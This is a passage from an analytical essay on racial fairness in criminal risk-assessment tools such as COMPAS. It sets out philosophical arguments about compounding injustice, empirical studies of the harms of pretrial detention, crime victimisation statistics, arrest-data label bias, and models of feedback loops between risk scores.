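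A tool fails the resulting test, and deepens racial stratification, if it does the minority group more harm than good. Suppose a court detains 100 Black defendants, and this spares other Black residents 120 units of harm from crime. Detention does 90 units of harm to the defendants and another 40 to their families and neighbours. The immediate effects alone leave the group 30 units better off, but including the harm to families and neighbours leaves it 10 units worse off, so the policy fails the test.

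This calculation does not use false positive rates. Huq points out that American law tolerates many false positives in street stops and pretrial detention, and that the social harms do not depend on whether a prediction was right. A child whose father is in jail is no better off if the father would otherwise have been re-arrested. The test counts the benefit of a correct prediction directly, as the crime it prevents. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe were both measuring the wrong thing.

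Huq thinks side effects are small compared with the harm of a murder or an armed robbery, so one threshold for everybody would be fair for serious violence. For less serious crime, the side effects may be as large as the direct costs and benefits, and the threshold for Black defendants should then be higher. Whether that follows depends partly on the assumption that most crime occurs within racial groups, because otherwise the people who bear the costs of detention are not the people who gain from it.

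An economist might object that detention costs white defendants more, because they earn more on average and so lose more income. Huq replies that it would be troubling to use existing inequality as a reason to discount the losses of Black defendants, that the ability to pay is a poor measure of welfare, and that poorer families have fewer resources to absorb the loss. The first two points are persuasive, since losing $500 can matter more to a person who has only $500. The third is an empirical claim. Huq presents it as likely but admits that data on the costs of detention are scarce.

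The test has two weaknesses. First, it adds up gains and losses within a group, so Hellman's example of the unfair exam counts against it. A policy could pass even if it ruined a few innocent Black defendants, provided that enough other Black residents became slightly safer. Huq accepts that such a transfer may matter morally but does not consider it a question of racial equity. Second, the test can work against its own purpose, because a policy that helped Black residents a little and white residents a lot would pass even though it widened the gap between them. Huq would usually keep such a policy and offset its effect by other means.

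### The duty not to compound injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that individuals have a moral reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by acting on it. An action compounds an injustice if the person acting takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for the action, and the action increases or entrenches the harm.

In Hellman's first example, Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. An insurer that prices by risk therefore charges her more for life insurance, so the abuse now harms her financially as well. In another example, Aliyah attended a school that received an unjustly small share of public money, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the necessary skills. The employer does not care why she lacks them, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility for deepening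 the injustice, because it chose the criteria and knew the background.

The extension from Amy to Aliyah makes the duty relevant to risk scores. Risk tools rarely record whether a defendant has suffered an injustice, but they do record jobs, arrests and addresses, which injustice may have affected. The actor does not have to be certain that injustice produced a risk factor. Good evidence is enough to create a reason against using that factor, and better evidence makes the reason stronger.

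The duty applies to accurate data too. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong from injustice that the data correctly record. Biased policing, for example, can distort arrest records, and better data would reduce that error. But if past injustice has made a person more likely to commit a crime, a more accurate score will only reflect that higher risk more closely. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* lists compounding injustice among six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, and notes that avoiding compounding injustice may mean making less accurate predictions.

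Hellman accepts that other considerations can outweigh the duty. A person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's violence comes from having been abused, because the danger outweighs the reason to stay. The same applies to courts, because other people's safety counts. Slobogin's (2020) Jotwell review, *Reconciling Risk and Equality*, explains what this could mean for risk tools. If a strong predictor outweighs the duty, a tool might have to drop unemployment, which may not predict very well, but could keep criminal history, which does. Criminal history is the main factor in every such tool, so the duty might change scores only slightly.

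It is also unclear why the duty should cover compounding injustice but not compounding misfortune. Hellman imagines Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and is now applying for parole. Crime in the family predicts reoffending, but perhaps nobody wronged Brett. If it still seems wrong to count his family background against him, there may be a similar reason not to compound misfortune. Hellman leaves this open. Accepting such a reason would extend the duty to most people with high risk scores, and the duty would then do little to explain why race matters.

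The duty, like the test based on stratification, applies to correct predictions as well as errors. A man whose high score comes from an unjust upbringing has the same complaint whether or not he would have been re-arrested. Equalising false positive rates would not remove the complaint, and could leave each defendant's score based on the same unjust facts.

### Unequal patterns and past wrongs

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks that the phrase "compounding injustice" covers two different concerns, one about worsening an unequal social pattern and the other about acting on a past wrong. He argues that the pattern is what mainly matters.

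Eidelson argues that a patterned inequality, one that follows a visible social line such as race, does more damage than an equally large inequality spread at random. Employers who notice the pattern begin to use race as a guide to skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the employers' belief. Segregation concentrates the losses among people who depend on one another, so the total harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. Stigma then leads the rest of society to see the result as normal, or to punish it.

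Distributing opportunities by predicted outcomes tends to preserve such a pattern, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. Disadvantage makes bad outcomes more likely, so the disadvantaged group gets fewer opportunities. Eidelson adds that the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. The argument is therefore forward-looking, and it fails wherever the remedy does not work. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of its new Black borrowers lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. A court would face the same difficulty if releasing more defendants increased crime in the neighbourhoods it meant to help.

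Eidelson doubts that acting on a past wrong is a separate wrong. Part of what seems bad in Amy's case is that the insurer makes life harder for someone already badly off, which would be equally bad if her misfortune were an illness. Another part is that the insurer seems to treat domestic violence as acceptable by profiting from what the violence predicts. To show that this second concern is about attitudes, he imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. American racism had done her little harm before then, so the decision had little to compound, but it still seems objectionable in the same way.

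Eidelson's main test case is a state that gives prisoners a personality test for propensity to violence and releases those who do well. One man does badly because he was abused as a child. The state has no interest in the abuse and would use the same test even if no child were ever abused. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man only what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. He compares the state to a company that opens a shop wherever there is unmet demand, and so opens one next to a business that is struggling after a robbery. The company makes the effects of the robbery worse, but it does not become a party to the crime.

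In a published reply, which Eidelson quotes, Hellman stood by her view and suggested that they may have different intuitions. The disagreement matters for courts because criminal history would probably predict re-arrest in a just society too. If Eidelson is right, using criminal history does not wrong a defendant merely because injustice contributed to the record, although the resulting detentions may still worsen the pattern.

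His own view, however, raises a problem in court. It supports helping particular people because their fates are tied to a group's position, rather than because anyone has wronged them. A white defendant whose risk came from childhood abuse would have no claim under it, while a Black defendant from a comfortable home might. An employer can perhaps explain such a policy as a way of changing its workforce, but a judge deciding whether to jail one person would find it harder to justify to the defendant it doesn't help.

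### Two informal versions

Two more arguments appear in everyday discussion of COMPAS, and neither depends on past injustice. The first is that a series of reasonable decisions can turn a small difference into a large one. In a career with many promotions, managers at each level may favour people who are likely to be promoted again at the next. A slight difference in average ability at the bottom can then become a very large difference in who reaches the top. Similarly, if members of one group are 10 per cent more likely to go forward at each of four stages in criminal justice (police stop, charge, detention and prison), they are 46 per cent more likely to pass through all four.

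This arithmetic shows how amplification could happen, but only if the 10 per cent difference persists at every stage. If the police stopped only people above a certain risk, the groups might differ much less among those they stopped, and a prosecutor who reasoned correctly would allow for that. The comparison with promotions fits the score itself better. A judge who predicts re-arrest is partly predicting what the police will do, just as a manager predicts what the next manager will do, so even a correct prediction can pass the police's choices on to the court.

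The other argument is about incentives. If belonging to a group raises a person's chance of punishment whatever that person does, obeying the law brings less reward. The incentive depends on how much a person's behaviour changes the chance of punishment, which ProPublica's false positive rates alone don't measure. In Broward County, 72 per cent of Black defendants who were re-arrested and 45 per cent of those who were not had higher-risk scores, a difference of 27 percentage points. For white defendants the figures were 52 and 23 per cent, a difference of 29 points. By this measure the two groups had nearly the same incentive, despite very different false positive rates. The comparison is rough, because COMPAS scores defendants before the two years in which their behaviour is tracked, so good behaviour in that period can improve only a later score.

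Opponents of both arguments reply that race cannot be separated from other predictors of crime. Impulsiveness and addiction, for example, may be more common in one group than in another, and a court that refused to consider anything correlated with race would have to ignore facts that clearly matter. This is a good objection to banning every correlated factor, but it has less force against the argument from incentives, which distinguishes factors by whether a person can change them. A defendant can avoid adding to a criminal record, at least where the police make arrests fairly, but cannot change a parent's imprisonment or the level of crime in the neighbourhood.

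## Do errors cost more in historically deprived communities?

The cycle-of-deprivation argument assumes that a mistaken detention does more harm to people with few resources. Economists have good evidence that detention harms poor defendants, but much less evidence that it harms them more than it would harm better-off defendants, or that the harm per person grows as detentions accumulate in one neighbourhood. Crime also does much of its damage in poor and Black communities, so mistaken releases cause harm there too.

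### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges tend to detain people with longer records, so a simple comparison of detained and released defendants would be misleading. In felony cases in the 75 largest American counties between 1990 and 2009, detained defendants had an average of 5.9 prior arrests, compared with 3.8 for released defendants (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*). If the detained group later struggled to find work, the cause might be their circumstances before the arrest.

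In a second article, *The US Pretrial System* (2021), Dobbie and Yang explain how researchers get round this. In some cities, chance largely determines which judge decides on bail, and some judges detain more people than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases, and the strict judge detains 500 defendants while the lenient judge detains 400. If the strict judge's group has 14 more convictions, and bail judges affect convictions only by detaining people, then the 100 extra detentions caused them. For those 100 defendants, detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points.

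That reasoning holds only if bail judges affect later outcomes solely through their detention decisions, which is plausible where a different judge runs the trial. Judges must also differ only in how strict they are. If one judge were strict about drugs and lenient about theft, and another the reverse, their two groups of detainees would contain different kinds of people, and the subtraction would no longer isolate the effect of detention.

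The result applies only to marginal defendants, those about whom judges disagree. In the largest study they made up about 13 per cent of the sample and were more likely than other defendants to face misdemeanour or non-violent charges. The method therefore reveals little about people whom nearly every judge would detain.

### Effects on the person detained

The largest study is *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018). They used court records for more than 400,000 people arrested in Philadelphia and Miami, mostly between 2007 and 2014, and matched over 300,000 of them to tax records. They compared defendants who spent at least three days in jail with those released sooner.

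| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conviction | +14.0 |
| Missing a court date | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ended | −18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12.1 |
| Formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |
| Receiving the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low earners | −10.5 |

Most of the extra convictions were guilty pleas. A defendant who has already spent weeks in jail can often plead guilty, receive a sentence equal to the time served and go home, so detention weakens the defendant's position in bargaining with the prosecutor. Detention also seems to have postponed arrests more than it prevented them, and Dobbie, Goldin and Yang report no net effect on future crime. (The two rows for new arrests do not simply add up, because one person can have an arrest in both periods.)

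The same figures give a rough idea of how many of these detentions were mistakes. People in jail cannot commit new crimes in the community, so a fall of 18.9 points suggests that about 19 in every 100 marginal defendants would have been re-arrested before their case ended if released. The true number is somewhat higher if some detainees got out partway through their case and were re-arrested anyway, but most of the 100 would probably not have been re-arrested. The averages in the table therefore mostly describe false positives, at least if the outcome that matters is re-arrest before trial.

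Other researchers agree that detention makes convictions more likely, but disagree about how much. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, estimated the increase in Philadelphia at 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50 per cent. About 5.3 points of this came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, had their charges dropped or entered a diversion programme. Stevenson also found that detention added 140 days to the time a person was sentenced to spend behind bars, whereas Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found only a small and statistically insignificant effect on imprisonment after trial. Both studies are careful and their data overlap, yet their estimates of the effect on convictions differ by a factor of two, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

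The evidence on later crime is also mixed. According to Dobbie and Yang, Leslie and Pope found partly offsetting effects in New York felony cases, much like those in Philadelphia and Miami. Gupta and colleagues studied money bail rather than detention itself, and found that setting it in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh raised the chance of a new crime by 0.7 percentage points a year and did almost nothing to bring people to court. Federal courts rarely use money bail, yet in *The Immediate Consequences of Federal Pretrial Detention* (2016), which covers 71 federal districts, release before trial was associated with shorter sentences. So the harm detention does to a defendant's case does not seem to depend on money bail.

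### How firm the economic estimates are

The estimated 9.4-point fall in employment is very uncertain. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. The estimated loss of earnings is $948 a year, with a standard error of $1,128. Only the drop in the share of people receiving the tax credit is clearly distinguishable from zero.

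Dobbie and Yang combine the estimates, which they warn are noisy, into a lifetime loss of about $29,000 per detained person. Nearly two-thirds of that is lost earnings, the least certain part. The calculation assumes that the loss measured three to four years after the arrest continues unchanged for the rest of the person's working life.

In a broader calculation, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang add the costs of jail, of finding people who miss court and of later crime. They estimate that detaining a typical marginal defendant costs society between $55,143 and $99,124 on net. This leaves out any crime that the threat of detention deters among people whom the police never arrest. It also leaves out some costs to defendants and their families, such as care that a detained parent can't provide. Counting the deterred crime would lower the estimate and counting the other costs would raise it, but nobody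 knows which effect is larger.

### Does poverty make the harm greater?

Almost everyone in these studies was poor. Among defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who spent at least three days in jail, 32 per cent had had a formal job in the year before the arrest, and average annual income was $4,524. Among those released sooner, 42 per cent had had a job and average income was $7,223. Researchers can use a sample like this to show that detention harms poor people, but not to test whether it would harm better-off people less.

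Money bail makes it hard to compare poor and better-off defendants in jail anywhere in the United States. In 2009, 34 per cent of felony defendants in the largest counties stayed in jail because nobody paid their bail, and only 4 per cent because a judge had refused bail. The typical bail was $10,000, but defendants in New York City often stayed in jail over sums of $500 or less. Defendants with savings mostly pay and are released. Those who remain in jail tend to face serious charges, so researchers cannot simply compare them with poor defendants held on minor charges such as shoplifting.

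One relevant breakdown in the data doesn't clearly support the argument. All the economic effects were larger for defendants with no offence in the previous year. These defendants may have a clean record to lose, and a first conviction can close off jobs that a fifth would not. If that explains the difference, each extra detention might do less harm in a neighbourhood where many people already have records and few have formal jobs. But it might also do more harm there, since a person without savings may lose a home after a week in jail. Dobbie and Yang quote a public defender who described clients losing their jobs by missing a day's work, or their place in a shelter by missing a curfew. That is good evidence of how detention can hurt poor people, but not of how often it does or how a richer defendant would have fared.

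Even if each detention did the same harm to everyone, Black communities would bear more of it, because courts detain Black defendants more often. In 2009, 39 per cent of Black and 31 per cent of non-Hispanic white felony defendants in the largest counties stayed in jail until their cases ended. Comparisons of defendants with similar charges and records still show a gap in many places, though its size varies. In Harris County, Texas, Black defendants were 34 per cent more likely to be in jail than similar white defendants, while in Baltimore County they were 1 per cent less likely. The cycle-of-deprivation argument also requires that each detention does more harm in Black communities, which these figures don't measure.

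### Families and neighbourhoods

More than half of the people in pretrial detention have children under 18. Relatives often pay the bail and take over the childcare, so estimates that count only the harm to defendants probably understate the total. Huq argues that these side effects fall mainly on minority families, and counts them in his test of a risk tool. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, lists extra burdens on communities where many people are incarcerated among the objections to risk prediction. This is not separate evidence, because Narayanan cites Huq for it.

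Researchers who have used the judge-assignment method to study imprisoned parents have found different effects on children. In Sweden, Dobbie, Grönqvist and colleagues found that a parent's imprisonment led to more teenage crime and less employment in early adulthood. The harm was concentrated in the most disadvantaged families, and they detected no effect in better-off ones. In Ohio, Norris, Pecenco and Weaver found that a parent's imprisonment made the children less likely to go to prison themselves. Imprisoning a parent may deprive a child of an income and a carer, but it may also remove a violent parent from the home or deter the child from crime. The balance of these effects could easily differ between countries.

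The Swedish result comes closest to directly supporting the claim that the same punishment hurts deprived families more. But it concerns prison sentences after conviction, and a few days or weeks of pretrial detention may have different effects. If the Ohio result applied to these families, counting the effect on children would weaken the case for release.

Dobbie and Yang had no random assignment to rely on for whole communities, so they compared counties. In counties where the detention rate rose by 10 percentage points more between 2000 and 2009, the poverty rate rose by 1.41 points more and the employment rate fell by 2.06 points more. These associations were typically stronger for the groups most exposed to detention, such as working-age Black people. A detention rate 10 points higher in 1990 was also associated with a lower predicted adult income for children whose parents were at the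 25th percentile of income, by 0.66 of a percentile in the national ranking.

The employment link calls for caution because it seems larger than job losses among detained people alone would produce. American police make more than 10 million arrests a year. If courts detained an extra 10 per cent of those people, there would be about 1 million more detentions, and a 9.4-point fall in employment would leave about 94,000 fewer of them in work. That is 0.04 per cent of the roughly 240 million American adults. Ten years of such losses, with nobody returning to work, would come to about 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the drop in the county data. The rest would have to come from effects on other people or from something else happening in those counties. The period includes the recession of 2007 to 2009, when a county that lost jobs would also have had more defendants who couldn't pay bail. Dobbie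 and Yang call the county analysis exploratory.

Fewer studies examine whether imprisonment does more harm once it becomes common in a neighbourhood. Todd Clear and Dina Rose argued that removing many residents weakens the ties that keep an area orderly. In Tallahassee, Florida, they and their colleagues found that moderate rates of prison admission were followed by less crime the next year and very high rates by more, as the concentrated version of the argument predicts. But the neighbourhoods with the most prison admissions were already the most troubled, and a correlation in one city can't separate the effect of imprisonment from that of the conditions that led to it.

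### Who is harmed by a mistaken release

A false negative also has a victim, at least when the new arrest is for a crime against somebody. The official survey of crime victims includes crimes that people did not report to the police, so it does not depend on where the police patrol. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives these rates of violent victimisation per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. The right-hand column excludes simple assault, which covers less serious attacks and threats.

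| Group | All non-fatal violence | Excluding simple assault |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.4 | 11.2 |
| White | 22.1 | 8.6 |
| Hispanic | 23.5 | 7.9 |
| Household income under $25,000 | 38.3 | 23.4 |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 22.4 | 6.5 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 23.5 | 8.0 |
| $100,000–$199,999 | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| $200,000 or more | 22.1 | 8.0 |

The difference in victimization between Black and white people is small for violence overall and larger for serious violence. Income matters more, but mainly for the poorest households. People in households with less than $25,000 a year suffered serious violence about three times as often as anyone else, while the other income groups differed little and in no clear order. The poorest group also had the highest rate in 2023, at 18.7 per 1,000.

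The 2024 figures have unusually wide margins of error because the Bureau of Justice Statistics was testing a new questionnaire and gave the old one to only half of the sample, as Asher (2026) explains in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*. The 2023 survey suggested a widening racial gap. Johnson (2024) reports in *Violent Victimization is Decreasing–But Not for Everyone* that serious non-fatal violence fell that year for white and Hispanic people but rose for Black people.

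Crime has since dropped sharply. The violent crime rate fell by 9.7 per cent in 2025 and murder fell by 18.1 per cent, according to FBI figures that Axios reviewed in *FBI* (2026). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* reports that serious non-fatal violence fell by a quarter, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000. These headline figures do not show who benefited, and the bureau will not publish final estimates until 2027. Its 2025 rates are also not comparable with those in the table, because its new questionnaire picks up more crime than the old one.

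The racial gap is far larger for homicide, which a survey of victims cannot cover. Using police data, Remrey (2025) reported 21.3 homicides per 100,000 Black people and 3.2 per 100,000 white people in *Homicide Victimization in the United States, 2023*. The Violence Policy Center's *Black Homicide Victimization in the United States* found similar rates of 22.4 and 3.5 for 2024. The centre campaigns against gun violence, but it used death records from the federal health agency. Black people were 13.7 per cent of the population in 2024 and 52.2 per cent of homicide victims.

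Such figures suggest that false negatives affect many of the same communities as false positives. A released defendant usually goes home, and violence often involves people who know one another. Among Black murder victims in 2024 whose relationship to the killer had been identified by police, 77 per cent knew the killer. The true share could be lower, because killings by strangers are harder to solve and the relationship is unknown for 34 per cent of Black victims in Remrey's 2023 data.

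This is still an inference. The statistics cover all victims, not only the victims of people whom a court released by mistake, and most released defendants who are arrested again are accused of crimes much less serious than murder. Sixteen per cent of the felony defendants released in the largest counties in 2009 were arrested again within a year, and only about half of those arrests were for felonies. Household income is also an imperfect proxy for neighbourhood, and a national sample of about 109,000 people includes too few residents of any one area to measure local risk.

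If the overlap is real and the Philadelphia and Miami estimates apply, detaining marginal defendants from a neighbourhood would make its residents safer for some months and then expose the same residents to more crime. For every 100 detained, about 19 fewer would have a new arrest before trial. After their cases ended, about 12 more would have one, and three or four years later about 9 fewer would have a formal job.

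Poverty may also increase the harm of crime. A family without savings or insurance suffers more from a stolen car, just as it suffers more from a lost wage. If deprivation doubled the harm of both mistaken detention and mistaken release, a threshold based on the ratio of the two harms would not change. The cycle-of-deprivation argument therefore holds only if deprivation increases the harm of detention by a larger factor than it increases the harm of crime. None of these studies compares the two increases.

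### How to test whether deprivation increases the harm

Researchers could test the claim about individuals by adding defendants' home addresses to the judge-assignment data. They would then estimate

effect of detention = b + c × deprivation of the home neighbourhood

where b is the effect in an area of average deprivation and c is the change in the effect for each step up in deprivation. If the argument is right, c should point towards more harm. To concentrate on errors, they could run the test on defendants with low risk scores, since few of them would have had a new arrest if released. They would also need to separate neighbourhood from personal poverty, because a poor person in a comfortable area and a poor person in a deprived one might fare differently.

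Such a study would have to be very large. If researchers split the Philadelphia and Miami sample into a more deprived and a less deprived half, the standard error of the difference in employment effects would be about 11 percentage points, twice that of the overall estimate. The difference would have to exceed 22 points to be statistically significant, but the average effect is only 9.4. If detention did twice as much harm in the more deprived half, researchers would need roughly 26 times as many defendants, or close to nine million, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would have to pool records from many cities, or study outcomes that they can measure more precisely than employment.

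Researchers could test for harm to neighbours by comparing neighbourhoods, since in any year chance will send more of one neighbourhood's defendants to strict judges than another's. They could look at what happens afterwards to residents who were never arrested, including their jobs, their children's school attendance and the crimes they suffer, and see whether an extra detention does more damage where many people are already in jail. To measure how often a mistaken release harms the defendant's own neighbourhood, they would also need to link released defendants' new offences to the victims' home addresses.

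## Do arrest records and risk scores reinforce each other?

The cycle-of-deprivation argument also depends on a feedback loop in which detention raises later risk scores. Part of that loop may come from records alone, because risk tools are trained on arrest data, and arrests depend on policing as well as crime. Researchers have evidence for some links in the loop, but the work on repeated risk scoring described below only models the whole loop and does not observe it in a court.

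### Label bias

Courts want to prevent crime, but the designers of risk tools mostly have arrest records. Label bias is the error that results when arrests misrepresent crime differently across groups.

Most violence never leads to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in the 2019 national victim survey said they had reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson cites FBI figures for 2017 showing that police solved 45.6 per cent of the violent offences they knew about, and 17.6 per cent of the property offences, by making an arrest. Together, the two figures for violence suggest that fewer than one violent offence in five ends in an arrest.

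A low arrest rate does not by itself favour one group over another. If police caught one offender in five everywhere, re-arrest scores would understate everyone's offending to the same degree. The problem arises when the chance of arrest differs between groups. In this invented example, a tool gives the same score to 100 people from each of two neighbourhoods.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
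|---|---|---|
| People who commit a new crime | 30 | 60 |
| Share of those people whom police arrest | 60% | 30% |
| People with a re-arrest | 18 | 18 |

The score is calibrated to arrest, since 18 per cent of each group are re-arrested. But the same score corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of a new crime in one neighbourhood and a 60 per cent chance in the other. Comparing scores with later re-arrests, as Flores and colleagues did for COMPAS, would not reveal this difference.

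Giving a risk assessment tool more information can make it worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes a simulation in which arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood. One model predicts from earlier arrests alone, and a second also uses the neighbourhood. The second model is better at predicting arrests, but in some conditions it is worse at predicting crime. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), which restates the example, this happens when neighbourhood and criminal behaviour are only weakly correlated. In that case, the neighbourhood is mostly an indicator of how heavily police patrol there.

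### Drug offences

In 2017, police arrested Black Americans at more than twice the per-capita rate of white Americans for every type of crime except drink-driving, drunkenness and breaches of liquor laws. For murder and robbery, the ratio was about seven to one. Mayson points out that such a gap could come from unequal enforcement, unequal rates of offending or both. Separating the two requires a measure of crime that does not depend on the police.

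Surveys can measure drug use without relying on arrest records. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Drug arrests as a whole seem to follow the same pattern. A survey of young people in three cities found large racial differences in police contact even among those who reported similar offending. In another study that Mayson cites, the racial make-up of the neighbourhood explained differences in arrest that young people's own delinquency did not.

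The evidence that drug arrests overstate the racial gap in drug crime is fairly strong, although people may lie about their offences and surveys of drug use do not measure dealing. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that many risk tools still count an arrest for any new crime, including drug crimes. ProPublica's measure of re-arrest was similarly broad, so some of the difference in Broward County's base rates may come from drug enforcement, though it is impossible to tell how much from the published rates.

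### Violent offences

Victims of violence can often describe their attacker, and the racial mix of offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crime. Some criminologists therefore treat arrests for violent crime as a nearly unbiased measure of offending.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the police had recorded both as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

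| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every type of offence, the opposite of what the usual account of biased policing would predict. Most of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black, while in Nashville 54 per cent led to an arrest and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a white one. Detroit had a similar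 effect on Michigan's figures.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Under either explanation, a low arrest rate is not a sign that the police treat Black communities well.

The figures also don't rule out discrimination against individual Black suspects. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger also found fewer arrests overall when the offender was Black, but when Black and white people committed an offence together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. After Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the details of each crime, the remaining racial differences were mostly small, and their direction varied with the victim's race and the type of place. The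 records also omit unreported crimes, and some police agencies may leave out incidents that led to no arrest.

These results seem to conflict with the victim surveys. If police solve fewer of the crimes that Black people commit, Black people should make up a smaller share of arrests than of the offenders whom victims describe. Differences in reporting could explain the conflict, because Black victims tend to report crimes more often and most violence occurs within racial groups. Suppose victims report 40 per cent of violence by white offenders and police make arrests in 56 per cent of those cases. Then 22 per cent of offences end in an arrest. If police make arrests in 42 per cent of reported cases involving Black offenders, victims would have to report 53 per cent of violence by Black offenders to reach the same 22 per cent. It is unclear whether reporting differs by that much.

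Differences between places in how often crimes lead to arrest may matter more to a risk tool than race itself. If 40 of every 100 people released in Memphis and in Nashville each committed one simple assault, police would arrest about 10 of the 40 in Memphis and 22 of the 40 in Nashville. A tool built on Tennessee's arrests would then understate the risk of assault among people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black. A score for any re-arrest combines this error with the opposite error for drug offenses, and the net effect could go either way. Arrest rates also differ by type of crime. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a tool may underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

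### From one score to the next

Label bias can distort a single score. A loop also needs each score to affect the next one, which could happen as follows:

1. Police arrest somebody, and the arrest or a conviction goes on the person's record.
2. After a later arrest, a risk tool counts that record and produces a higher score.
3. The judge sees the score and detains the person.
4. Detention makes a conviction more likely, and may cost the person a job or a home.
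5. The next tool counts the new conviction and produces a higher score still.

Risk assessment tools use a person's criminal record to calculate their score. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, adds points for earlier convictions. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang studied Philadelphia and Miami and found evidence that pretrial detention makes conviction more likely. But they found no net effect on future crime, so detention may add to a person's convictions without adding to their arrests.

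Some features of risk scores counteract the feedback loop between arrests and scores. Scores usually fall as people get older. The Public Safety Assessment also counts court dates missed in the previous two years, which people cannot add to while they are in jail.

*Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, is the most direct attempt to measure such a loop. It used criminal cases filed in Philadelphia in 2011 to test whether people with longer sentences later received more prison time. The main analysis covered 6,215 cases and adjusted for criminal record, age, sex, race and the seriousness of the offence. Each extra day of a sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of new prison sentences by two years after the person's earliest release date. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug-dealing offence, the figure was 0.094 days.

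If the link is causal, an extra year in prison leads to about 47 further days. Those 47 days would lead to another 6, and the total would level off at about 54 days beyond the original year.

The link may not be causal. Judges may have given longer sentences to people who seemed more likely to reoffend because of facts the court summaries omit, such as a juvenile record. Laufer acknowledges this problem. The association also weakened when the follow-up period was longer. A Michigan study that Laufer cites is better evidence because it compared people whose cases went to different judges by chance. In that study, a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 per cent.

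Neither result is about risk scores. Philadelphia's judges did not use an algorithm for sentencing at the time, so the thesis concerns a loop between earlier and later sentences, which could exist with or without such a tool.

### Laufer's urn model

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) uses a standard model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, to explore what repeated scoring might do. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. Drawing blue represents a high-risk label, and drawing red represents a low-risk label. After each draw, the ball goes back with k more of the same colour, so every label makes the same label more likely next time.

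The results depend on k. With k at 0.1 (the model allows fractions of a ball), one high-risk label raises the chance of another from 50 to 52 per cent, and most people stay near 50 per cent however often they are assessed. With k at 10, one label raises the chance to 92 per cent, and people who began with identical risks drift towards 0 or 100 per cent, depending on their first few random draws.

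The urn model does not by itself widen a gap between groups. Suppose a person's urn holds three blue balls and two red, so the chance of drawing blue, which means a high-risk label, is 60 per cent. If k is 1, one ball of the drawn colour is added after each draw. The next chance of a high-risk label is then 4/6 after a blue draw and 3/6 after a red one, which averages to 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, or 60 per cent again. If Black defendants start with a higher average risk than white defendants, the gap therefore stays the same size on average.

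The groups diverge only if each new assessment adds some bias of its own. In the thesis, Laufer gave race a weight of 0.01 at every assessment, a bias that an ordinary test of the tool might miss, and concluded that Black defendants would eventually approach a risk of 100 per cent and white defendants a risk of 0. This would take a very long time. If both groups started at 50 per cent, the average risk after ten assessments would be about 55 per cent for Black defendants and 45 per cent for white defendants. That 10-point gap would still be a serious injustice, but it is far smaller than the gap Laufer predicted. The formula also breaks down after about a hundred assessments, when the weight on each new label becomes negative.

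In this model, a high-risk label raises a person's later risk whatever the person does. Laufer describes the results as "purely theoretical". In practice, they are useful as a warning that studies that check a tool at a single point in time could miss a small bias that builds up over a person's life.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

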